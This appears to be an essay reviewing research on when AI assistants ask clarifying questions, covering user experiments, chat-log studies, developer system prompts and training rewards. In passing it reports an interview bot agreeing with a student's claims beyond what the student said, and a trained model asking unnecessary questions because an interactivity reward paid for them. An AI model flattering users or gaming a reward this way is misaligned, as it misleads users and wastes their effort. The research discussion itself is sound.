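A manager who has just answered an assistant's questions may read the resulting plan less critically. The questions should make the plan fit the team better, but they could also give the manager the impression that the assistant has already thought of everything. Simulated users can't show whether this happens, so testing it requires experiments with people.

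### Two questions and a planted fault

*Is That Clear?* (November 2026) tested 180 people, each of whom used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, planning a trip to New York or arranging the installation of a smart lock. Half got an answer straight away, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first. Every answer was about 200 words long, with one paragraph for each of the three parts of the decision.

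Each part had a firm requirement and left one preference open. The lock had to be in place within a week, for example, but people could choose between fitting it themselves and having someone else do it. The assistant asked only about preferences, and only for two of the three parts. Each person saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty answer might follow the person's wish to fit the lock themselves, then mention that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements appeared next to the chat, so people could find the fault by checking the answer against them.

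People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the other group) and felt that it understood their needs better. They also felt less need to double-check its answers, though they didn't report trusting it more in general. They reviewed each answer for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%.

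Acceptance was highest when the fault was in a part of the decision that the questions had covered.

| What people did with a faulty answer | No questions | Questions, but not about the faulty part | Questions about the faulty part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 37% | 23% |
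| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 43% | 37% |

When the fault was in the part that the assistant hadn't asked about, people did about as well as those who got no questions. Across both kinds of fault, people named the fault in 30% of responses after questions and 38% without them. That difference could be due to chance, as could the difference in noticing. The experiment shows that people accepted more faulty answers after questions, but it is less clear that they found fewer faults.

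The questions also changed the assistant's answers. People who answered questions got paragraphs that matched their stated preferences, while the group without questions got one of the two options at random, which would suit them about half the time. Some people in that group probably rejected a faulty answer because it suggested the wrong kind of earbuds, without noticing the fault. Consistent with this, the group without questions asked for changes based on taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for the group that answered questions.

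Acceptance of correct answers rose too, from 61% to 76%. People became more willing to accept any answer, but they didn't become worse overall at telling correct answers from faulty ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

The comparison between covered and uncovered parts is harder to dismiss, because everyone in it had answered questions. But it has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the paragraph that the questions didn't cover followed a randomly chosen preference, and a poor fit might have made people look at it more closely. To separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of personalisation, researchers would have to personalise some answers without asking anything, or ask questions and then ignore the replies.

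The manager could easily fall into this pattern. Suppose the assistant asks which day suits the team for planning and whether reviews should be short, and the plan follows both answers. The manager may feel that the assistant has dealt with the schedule, and not notice that the first planning day falls on a public holiday.

The false premise about releases would probably be even harder to catch, because the manager would have to doubt their own belief, while people in the experiment had the correct requirements in front of them. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. An assistant that asks several good questions about sprints could therefore make the manager more confident in a plan that still won't speed up releases.

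### Health answers with questions alongside

People may accept more questions when they can already see an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea at Google with people's own health questions. The study was partly a response to earlier evidence that models assess written medical cases accurately but do far worse when members of the public act out the same cases in conversation with them. People often don't know which details matter.

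In an interview study, ten people tried two versions of an assistant. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other had instructions to ask at least four questions before answering. Eight preferred the version that asked first, and one compared the experience to talking to a doctor. The result is encouraging for staged elicitation, but these people had agreed to spend an hour discussing a health problem with a researcher.

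In another small study, by contrast, the assistant gave longer answers with questions at the end or in the middle, and only one person in ten answered them directly. The others usually asked something new. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as rhetorical questions to think about. An assistant that puts "Where does finished work wait?" at the end of a four-page sprint plan may therefore get no answer, even though the question is the right one.

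In response, Sayres and colleagues designed their final system, Wayfinding AI, to ask questions in the main chat column and show its best answer so far in a column beside it. In a trial, 130 people used both Wayfinding AI and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot in random order, spending at least three minutes with each. Among the conversations that people shared, 88% of Wayfinding AI's first replies contained a clarifying question, compared with 8% of the ordinary chatbot's.

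Conversations with Wayfinding AI averaged 4.51 turns, compared with 3.69 for the ordinary chatbot. The increase came from people who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, whose conversations averaged 4.96 turns compared with 3.29. For other health questions, such as how to manage a known condition, there was no clear difference. This makes sense, because identifying the cause of a symptom often requires details the person hasn't mentioned.

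When people compared the two systems directly, they preferred Wayfinding AI for helpfulness, relevant questions, tailoring and understanding their goals. But they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which system they would choose for a future topic.

The trial can't show how much of the preference came from the questions, because the layout changed along with them. The layout may matter a lot, because a question doesn't make the user wait when an answer is already visible, and waiting is much of the burden of an extra turn. The trial also didn't measure whether the health answers were correct or whether people checked them. The result of *Is That Clear?* is a reason to measure both, since a well-tailored answer can make people less careful.

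Wayfinding AI mostly elicits information from users. Sayres and colleagues write that human experts ask members of the public for details, explore their wider goals, and reframe questions that depend on a false assumption. Sayres and colleagues built Wayfinding AI to ask for details, and they list reframing as something for future systems to learn. Wayfinding AI's success is therefore not evidence that asking questions makes an assistant better at challenging users.

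### Questions that make people reason

An assistant's questions can also challenge people. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had just over 200 people judge whether statements were logically valid. Some got a verdict and an explanation from an AI system, some got similar help phrased as a question, and some got no help. People identified flawed statements most accurately when they got questions.

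In the sprint conversation, an explanation might be, "Weekly sprints won't speed up releases, because finished work waits three weeks for approval." A question might be, "If finished work waits three weeks for approval, how would shorter sprints get it out sooner?" Both give the manager the relevant fact, but the question leaves the manager to draw the conclusion. It also asks the manager to defend a premise, unlike a question about which day suits the team for planning, which only asks for a preference.

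Leaving the conclusion to the reader may help because people tend to find even wrong explanations convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, which suggests they will reject a bad argument if something prompts them to examine it.

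A question can provide that prompt only if the person has the information to answer it. In Danry's experiment, the flaw was in the statement's logic, so people could find it by thinking carefully. In the manager's case, the assistant would first have to elicit information about the approvals.

In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning questions over a longer conversation. They built MAIKE, a chatbot that helps students improve an argumentative essay without writing any of it. MAIKE looks for weaknesses in the essay, drafts eight questions about them, and asks the most suitable one first. Each reply contains at most one question. In the paper's example, a student writes that getting the right answer means we have learned, and MAIKE asks how a right answer shows that.

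In a classroom study, 65 secondary-school students used either MAIKE or a control chatbot with the same language model and interface. The control also refused to write the essay, but it worked from a single tutoring prompt and didn't analyse the essay for weak points. After the researchers excluded three students who hardly did the task, 56% of the messages typed to MAIKE were about the argument itself, compared with 44% for the control. The rest were mostly about wording, placement and other practical matters.

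That difference is suggestive at best. Comparing each student's share of messages about ideas with their share about surface matters gave MAIKE an advantage of about 16 percentage points, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. Message counts also don't show that students reasoned better. Essay scores improved for about 40% of students across the study, and students who moved from discussing an idea to revising the essay tended to gain more, but stronger or more motivated students may be more likely both to work this way and to improve.

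MAIKE also changed several things at once, including how it chose questions and kept track of the student's earlier replies, so we can't attribute its advantage, if real, to asking one question per turn. I suspect looking for weak points first matters more, because in earlier tests with simulated users, models mainly needed help deciding what to ask about.

The effect of reasoning questions may also fade. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that people who repeatedly see the same reflective prompts will learn to answer them without thinking, as they learn to dismiss repeated warnings. It also warns that people may come to depend on the prompts and stop questioning things for themselves. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it fits ordinary experience with pop-up warnings. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge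 Work* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier systems that ask questions, saying they can raise engagement but often do nothing further to improve learning.

Both concerns favour saving reasoning questions for premises that matter. *Is That Clear?* suggests that one option is to ask them after the answer. Once an assistant has collected preferences and produced a schedule, it could ask the user to compare that schedule with their requirements. It might ask the manager, "Which step in this plan shortens the approval wait?" The experiment didn't test whether such a question would restore the attention that the earlier questions seemed to reduce. The question might also make the assistant less popular, because people often give lower ratings to systems that make them think harder, even when those systems help them avoid mistakes.

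### How much people tell an AI interviewer

Research interviews show elicitation more clearly because the interviewer's job is to get people to talk. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview about how students ask for academic help, with either a trained but non-expert person or an AI system. Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide and were instructed to ask one question at a time.

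| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity of answers, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI interviewer got 65% more text from students than human interviewers did, apparently because it was faster rather than because it asked better questions. The median interview lasted just under half an hour in both groups, but human interviewers took 39 seconds to read each answer and write the next question, while the AI took three. Students wrote shorter answers to the AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

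The number of questions also depended partly on the design, because the guide allowed at most 44 and seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that limit. A lower limit would have made the AI system look less productive.

More text didn't clearly mean better information. Nearly all answers were on topic in both groups, and the difference in specificity wasn't significant. But with so few students, the study can't rule out an advantage for human interviewers of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The AI system was also a small model, with seven billion parameters, so a current commercial model might do considerably better.

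Students could skip questions. Five students in the AI group skipped 22 in total, while nobody skipped a question from the human interviewer, even though the interviewer was only a name in a chat window. The five may have felt less rude skipping a machine's questions, or may have grown tired of its follow-ups. Results from human interviews, including the requirements interviews and counselling sessions, may overestimate how many questions people will answer for an assistant.

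### When the interviewer asks several things at once

A model may ask several questions at once even when instructed to ask one at a time. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice system based on GPT-4o interviewed 15 university students about how they used AI. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 66 of the 230 turns in which it asked something (28.7%) contained two or more questions.

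When asked several questions at once, students frequently answered only the first. The study doesn't report how often, and spoken questions are probably harder than written ones, because a listener has to remember the second question while answering the first, whereas someone typing can look back. Still, this is evidence from real conversations that people don't always answer every question in a batch, as simulations often assume they do.

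The bot also rarely asked people to expand on their answers. Zhang and colleagues counted only 21 turns that asked for an example or more detail about the last answer, and 116 that contained only an acknowledgement such as "that's interesting". The 21 is a minimum, because they put turns with several questions in a separate category even if one of those questions asked for detail.

The students noticed the acknowledgements and found them repetitive. When they praised the bot's listening, they mentioned its restatements of what they had said, which appeared in 30 turns. Those restatements resemble a counsellor's reflections and at least give a person something specific to correct. Five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable because no person was judging them, but another said this also removed the need to explain answers fully.

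Some of the bot's replies also agreed with the student. When one student suggested that companies might use AI simulations to train new staff, the bot said this could "definitely speed up learning processes" and improve accuracy, neither of which the student had claimed. In the same turn, the bot asked about possible downsides, and the student described several. That question was a mild challenge, and it brought out views the student probably wouldn't have shared in response to more encouragement. An assistant that told the manager weekly sprints were a great idea and then asked what might go wrong would send the same mixed message.

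GPT-4o is now an old model, and Zhang and colleagues describe their percentages as a snapshot of one version. Newer models may follow the instruction more reliably. Experimenters should check what the assistant actually asked, since a group meant to get sequential questions may be getting small batches.

### Better follow-ups or just more of them

An interview with adaptive follow-ups can seem better just because it contains more questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) gave the same people both adaptive and fixed follow-up questions to try to separate the effect of adapting questions from the effect of asking more of them.

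In one study, 46 adults typed answers to ten broad questions about their lives and then to three to five follow-ups that a DeepSeek model wrote in response. They then chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money. Twenty-six of them also answered four follow-ups that were the same for everyone. GPT-5 then tried to predict each person's choices from the interview.

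GPT-5 predicted the 26 people's choices with 40.2% accuracy from the interview with adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% from the one with fixed follow-ups. The difference could easily be chance. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because people answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas and wrote less in response to them. But the longer answers should have helped the predictions from the adaptive interview, and those weren't clearly more accurate.

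Adapting questions may still be useful. Across all 46 people, GPT-5 reached 39.2% with no information about the person, and guessing the most common answer reached 40.7%. If an hour of interviewing adds nothing to the predictions, switching four of the questions is unlikely to show an effect. In the simulated psychiatric interviews, where the interviewer had a list of definite facts to find, adaptive questions helped, especially with guarded patients.

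Su and colleagues also investigated why the interviews didn't help. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 453 wrong predictions against the transcripts, and for 85% of them it found nothing that would have distinguished the person's choice from the other options. People had described their values and habits in general terms, which rarely showed what they would do in a specific situation. The transcripts did contain information about personality, as adding the adaptive follow-ups raised GPT-5's success at identifying people's self-reported personality type from 33% to 54%. But that compares adaptive follow-ups with none, so fixed ones might have done just as well.

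The manager might similarly say that the team values speed and dislikes bureaucracy. An adaptive interviewer could spend several turns exploring those values without finding out about the approvals. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behaviour in similar situations, which here means asking what happened to the last release. That question doesn't depend on the manager's earlier answers, so it could be asked in a batch with others.

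### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No experiment appears to have compared people who get a chat assistant's questions all in one message with people who get the same questions one per turn. The closest is the small test of a navigation system, in which most people preferred a batch and answered it slightly faster. That test measured time and preference but not how much people revealed, and its short questions about an object are easier to batch than questions about how a team works.

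Less direct evidence points the other way. Sayres and colleagues note that when experts ask two questions at once in a text conversation, members of the public find it harder to answer concisely. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people give more informative answers to open questions in surveys run by a chatbot than in ordinary web forms. That finding supports conversation over forms, but it is weak evidence about pacing alone, because a chatbot can react to answers as well as spread its questions out.

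Web surveys can also show one question per screen or several. Experiments comparing the two are useful for studying effort and skipped answers, but they only partly match a conversation. A survey's next screen usually appears at once and often doesn't depend on the last answer, whereas an assistant can take several seconds to reply and can ask something new.

A good experiment would have to count answers rather than questions, because people may answer only part of a batch or abandon a sequence. Suppose the assistant has three questions and everyone answers the first. If it asks them in a batch and each of the other two gets an answer 60% of the time, it gets 2.2 answers per person on average. If it asks them in sequence and 10% of the remaining people leave before each new question, it gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The batch would elicit more only if about 30% or more left at each step.

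These percentages are invented, and losing a user is worse than missing an answer, which the assistant can recover. If the manager replies to a batch of questions with only the size of the team, the assistant can ask again, in a separate message, where finished work waits. That adds one turn, and only for people who skipped the question.

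## What deployed assistants do and how training changes it

In ordinary use, chat assistants have seldom asked anything before answering. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured this in real conversations. They used 55,344 from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they added 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another the user.

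GPT-4o-mini labelled each message by the act it performed, such as clarification, which settles what someone meant, or repair, which corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"). The table shows the share of each party's messages that performed each act.

| Act | Who does it | Chats with an AI assistant | Chats with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | Assistant | 2% | 2% |
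| Clarifying | User | 6% | 3% |
| Giving more than the user asked for | Assistant | 45% | 5% |
| Repairing a misunderstanding | User | 18% | 3% |
| Rewording the same request | User | 5% | 4% |

The paper's best-known finding, that models start clarification a third as often as humans, compares AI assistants (2%) with their users (6%). Human assistants also clarified only 2% of the time, so the low rate may be due more to the assistant's role than to being a machine. Users of AI assistants also have more to clarify, since nearly half of the replies they get contain more than they asked for.

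The labels are also rough. Three researchers checked the method on 108 messages, only seven of which were clarifications, and their early disagreements were mostly about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. The gap between 18% and 3% for repairs is harder to attribute to labelling errors, though the two sets of conversations involve different tasks.

### Why logs can't show that more questions would help

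In WildChat, users began with a repair or a similar sign of trouble 12% of the time. After one such message, the next was another 30% of the time. An early misunderstanding may well cause later ones, and if so, a good question at the start would prevent several problems. But difficult requests would produce the same pattern even if no question could have helped.

Comparing conversations with and without a question from the assistant has a similar flaw. An assistant presumably asks more often when a request is hard, so the conversations where it asks could end worse even if every question helped. To measure the benefit, a developer would have to make the assistant ask in a random half of similar conversations and find out how the work turned out.

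Logs also don't show problems that the user never notices. A manager who takes the sprint plan, says thanks and leaves looks satisfied, even though releases will still wait three weeks for approval under that plan. The log may also look the same whether a user gave up in frustration or got what they needed.

Shaikh and colleagues built a test from the logs that shares these limits. They trained a small model to predict from a user's message alone whether the user's next message would show trouble, then picked 1,740 requests with especially confident predictions. The model's accuracy was a modest 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Seven assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked no question 96% of the time when the test called for none, but asked one only about 2% of the time when it did call for one. The test treats "What causes tailbone pain?"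 as needing clarification, for example, though an assistant could reasonably answer it with a list of common causes. The test therefore measures whether assistants ask questions where the model predicts trouble, not whether asking would help users.

### What developers tell assistants to do

Those assistants are now old, but at least one major product has since made answering first an explicit policy. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the standing instructions that its chat apps give a model before each conversation. The April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 say that when minor details are missing, people usually want a reasonable attempt and "not to be interviewed first". They tell Claude to ask at the start only if it can't answer without the information, such as when the user refers to a missing attachment. If a tool such as search or a calendar could settle the matter, Claude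 should try that before asking. The software developer Simon Willison lists this section among the additions since the previous version.

On pacing, the prompt also instructs Claude to try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. The manager's request seems complete, so the exception for unanswerable requests wouldn't apply, and the manager would probably get a sprint plan with one question at the end. People in Google's health study rarely answered questions placed there. The prompt separately describes Claude as willing to push back on users, constructively and kindly, but doesn't specify when to check a premise. Newer models may have different prompts.

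A wrong guess can do more damage when an assistant can act as well as write. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It tells assistants to work out which actions are sensitive to their assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the value-of-information rule.

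### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic's write-up of the report.

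Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. Another 12% of stops were for missing credentials or access, and 11% were for approval. No category covers telling the user that a premise looks wrong, but Claude classified the stops itself, and some challenges could have been counted as choices between approaches. For example, an agent might offer to speed up releases by changing the approval process instead of the sprints.

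The most common reason people interrupted the agent was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%). So even when the agent doesn't ask for information, users sometimes supply it after work has started. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but they also more often let the agent run without approving each step.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. This is compatible with a chat prompt that discourages interviewing the user, because a user can replace a bad chat answer in seconds but may lose an hour to a bad coding job. The data can't show whether Claude Code asks at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans the work before changing any code, also affect how often it asks.

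Research agents have a similar reason to ask questions before they start, since a search can take many minutes, but the ones tested in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* rarely did.

### Why raters prefer an answer

A system prompt can only adjust habits that a model already has from training. Developers commonly show raters a conversation with two possible replies and ask which is better, then train the model to produce the kind of reply that raters choose. Suppose one reply gives a manager a complete sprint plan and the other asks, "Where does finished work wait before release?" The rater can see what the plan offers, but the question's value depends on the manager's answer and what the assistant does with it, and the rater sees neither.

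In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models guess what users mean. They propose judging a reply after one more exchange. They start with factual questions that have several annotated answers and treat each answer as belonging to a different user. For example, a question about "football" could come from fans of two different sports. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulated version of each user replies to each clarifying question, and the model then gives a final answer.

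Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. Ties go to the direct answer because it saves a turn. The model then trains on pairs of candidates ranked by score.

Suppose ten managers send the same request for weekly sprints. Planning delays releases for seven of them, and approvals delay releases for the other three. The answer key lists, for each manager, the plan that fits the real cause.

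- If the model writes the sprint plan at once, 7 of the 10 managers get the right plan.
- If it asks where finished work waits, the three managers mention approvals. The model then writes the right plan for two of them but gives the third a sprint plan anyway. With the original seven, that makes 9 out of 10.

The question scores 9 and the sprint plan scores 7, so training makes the model more likely to ask the question. If planning were the cause for all ten managers, both replies would score 10 and the tie would go to the sprint plan.

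Zhang and colleagues tested this with three small models on 1,960 questions. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well its answers matched the full set of correct ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Same, then trained on ratings of the next reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
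| Same, then trained on the result after the user replies | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on ratings of the next reply helped Llama 2 but did little for the other two models, while training on the later result helped all three. This supports the idea that a question is hard to judge without seeing what follows.

The simulated users had an unrealistic advantage because each one could see the answer it was supposed to want. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply could still hint at it. On questions with only one correct answer, Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 when it answered at once to 42.9 with the best training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help even when nothing is ambiguous. But hints could also explain the gain, and a real person asking a factual question usually can't provide them.

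Teaching a model when to ask was harder. After this training, a version of Llama 3 that could choose between asking and answering asked 57% of the time. Its score rose only slightly, from 28.2 to 29.1.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea beyond a single exchange. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns, and a scoring rule rates the whole thing:

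Reward = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

The task score depends on the final product, for example on whether a program passes its tests. λ sets the size of the penalty for long conversations. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The value of a reply is the average reward over several simulated continuations.

In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, without asking whether the user wanted this. The trained model asked about the user's preferences first. A judge rating only the immediate reply preferred the program. The question did better in simulated conversations, especially those that ran for two or three more turns, because it eventually led to a correct program.

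The interactivity term can also reward unnecessary questions. As an invented example, suppose that answering at once and asking an unnecessary question first both lead to a perfect result, with a task score of 1. Answering at once might have a length penalty of 0.2 and an interactivity score of 0.3, for a reward of 1.1. Asking first might raise the penalty to 0.3 and interactivity to 0.8, for a reward of 1.5. The trained model did ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

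Wu and colleagues report that their trained model performed tasks 18.5% better on average, in relative terms, than a model prompted to ask questions. Success rose from 11% to 13% on coding and from 12.5% to 16.5% on maths, and a measure of similarity to the target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, was weak at these tasks to begin with.

In the same study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The version prompted to ask questions took the longest, and one user complained that it kept asking the same things. Training therefore seems to produce better-chosen questions than a general instruction to ask. However, people rated the quality of their own documents, and *Is That Clear?* found that after answering questions, people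 looked less closely at the answers they received.

### Fewer and better questions about software

A newer method rewards the questions themselves. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that reads an incomplete report of a software fault and asks questions before a separate agent starts the repair. Running the agent after every set of questions would have made training too expensive, so they scored each set on four qualities:

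Reward = ¼ (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report. Diversity penalises repetition and stock questions that would suit any report. Answerability is the share of questions whose answers are in the complete report. Relevance gives more weight to information that predicted successful repairs in an earlier analysis, and error messages get the most weight. A set of questions that fails one stage scores nothing for the later ones, so the model can't earn points by asking easy questions about facts it already has.

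| Who asks the questions | Faults repaired | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched a much larger model while asking 41% fewer questions. The gap between their success rates, 36.8% versus 35.6%, is only three tasks out of 250, so the reduction in questions is the more meaningful result. Success fell to 24.4% without the answerability score, little better than asking no questions, and to 32.0% without the relevance score. Even the full version asked many questions that couldn't be answered from the complete report.

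The argument for the relevance weights is weaker. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that the details people most often omit aren't the most useful ones, because expected behaviour is missing from 65% of vague reports and error information from 33%. Their table reverses the two percentages. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful detail and the one most often missing. The weights might still help, but they wouldn't be correcting the mismatch the paper describes.

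### Learning not to build on early guesses

An assistant also has to use information that arrives late, whether or not it asked. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's early guesses hurt its later answers, using Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. They took finished conversations, deleted all the model's earlier replies, and had it write the last one again. Accuracy rose from 17% to 54% on calling software tools and from 60% to 78% on maths. It rose by about five points on database queries and on coding, though the coding difference could be due to chance.

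These gains are far larger than those Li, Li and colleagues found in a similar test. The difference may come from the tasks or from the models, since their test included much newer ones. Early guesses evidently do serious harm in some systems, but they may not explain most of the loss in current ones.

Zheng and colleagues then trained the model to reply as if its earlier messages weren't there. The model writes a reply in an ordinary staged conversation. A slowly updated copy of the model is given only the user's messages and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the reply. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. For the final answer, the copy is also given a restatement of the whole task. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from a copy of itself.

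| Staged task | Before training | Best alternative method | MAIGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 70.5% | 77.0% | 82.5% |
| Calling software tools | 17.8% | 24.5% | 46.8% |
| Database queries | 42.2% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Writing code | 80.6% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Average | 52.8% | 57.6% | 66.1% |

Average accuracy with the full prompt barely changed, from 79.3% to 78.6%, so the model didn't lose this skill while gaining the other. In the sprint conversation, this kind of training might help an assistant abandon its first plan after hearing about the approvals. It wouldn't make the assistant more likely to ask about them, because the simulated user in these tasks eventually reveals everything.

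### Asking correctly and still answering wrongly

A model can learn to ask clarifying questions without learning to use the answers. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) trained two small models on conversations about companies' financial tables, where each user message was either clear or ambiguous. Before training, the models almost never asked a question when they should have. After training, they asked in 68% and 71% of those cases and still answered nearly all the clear messages directly.

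Final answers improved much less. When the models correctly chose to ask about an ambiguous message, they then gave the right answer only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is now interpreting the user's reply.

That conclusion is plausible, but the percentages combine two failures, asking the wrong question and answering incorrectly after getting the information. The simulated user gave a useful reply only if the model's question matched the one in the answer key, and otherwise said "irrelevant". A model that asked about the wrong year would be counted as correctly choosing to ask, but would then fail because it never got the information. Even with the right year, these small models would still have to find figures in a table and calculate with them. Separating the two failures would require measuring accuracy only on conversations where the question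 matched.

Stronger models seem to have less trouble with this. In *SWE-Clar*, they usually understood the requirements they had uncovered. The coding agent that worked with CLARITI also achieved most of the performance it had with the complete report. Whether asking or using the answer limits performance therefore depends on the model and the task, so a developer needs to measure the two separately.

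### Whether any reward pays for a challenge

None of these methods directly rewards disputing a premise, and some would discourage it. In Zhang and colleagues' training, a reply succeeds if users get the answer they expected. Suppose all ten managers expect a sprint plan, including the three whose releases are waiting for approval. Writing the plan immediately would score 10, while asking first would score 8 because two managers would get a plan about approvals instead. The conversations are the same as before, when asking first won by 9 to 7.

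CLARITI's reward has a more direct problem because it favours eliciting facts that might undermine a premise over questioning the premise itself. If the manager blames long sprints for the delay, they have already answered "Are long sprints really what's holding up releases?" The non-redundancy score could therefore penalise that question, even though it is the most important one to ask. A question about where finished work waits would score better because the answer would add a new detail.

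Zheng and colleagues' method trains a model to respond as it would with a cleaner history. If the model accepts the manager's premise when it sees only the manager's messages, the method will train it to keep accepting that premise. Su and Healey's training examples cover the choice between asking and answering but have no separate label for disputing what the user said.

Wu and colleagues' reward leaves more room for disagreement, because the task score could in principle measure whether releases get faster instead of whether the manager receives the requested document. Ratings from people might also help a little, since one person in the study complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But a satisfied user can still be wrong, and a single comment is weak evidence that people generally reward disagreement.

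Even a reward based on faster releases might not teach a model to challenge anyone. The model could write a plan about approvals and earn the full reward without explaining why it had dropped the sprints. To prevent that, the simulated manager would have to believe in weekly sprints and reject any plan that ignored them without a convincing reason. The training would also need to include the seven managers whose premise is true, to penalise challenges to true premises.
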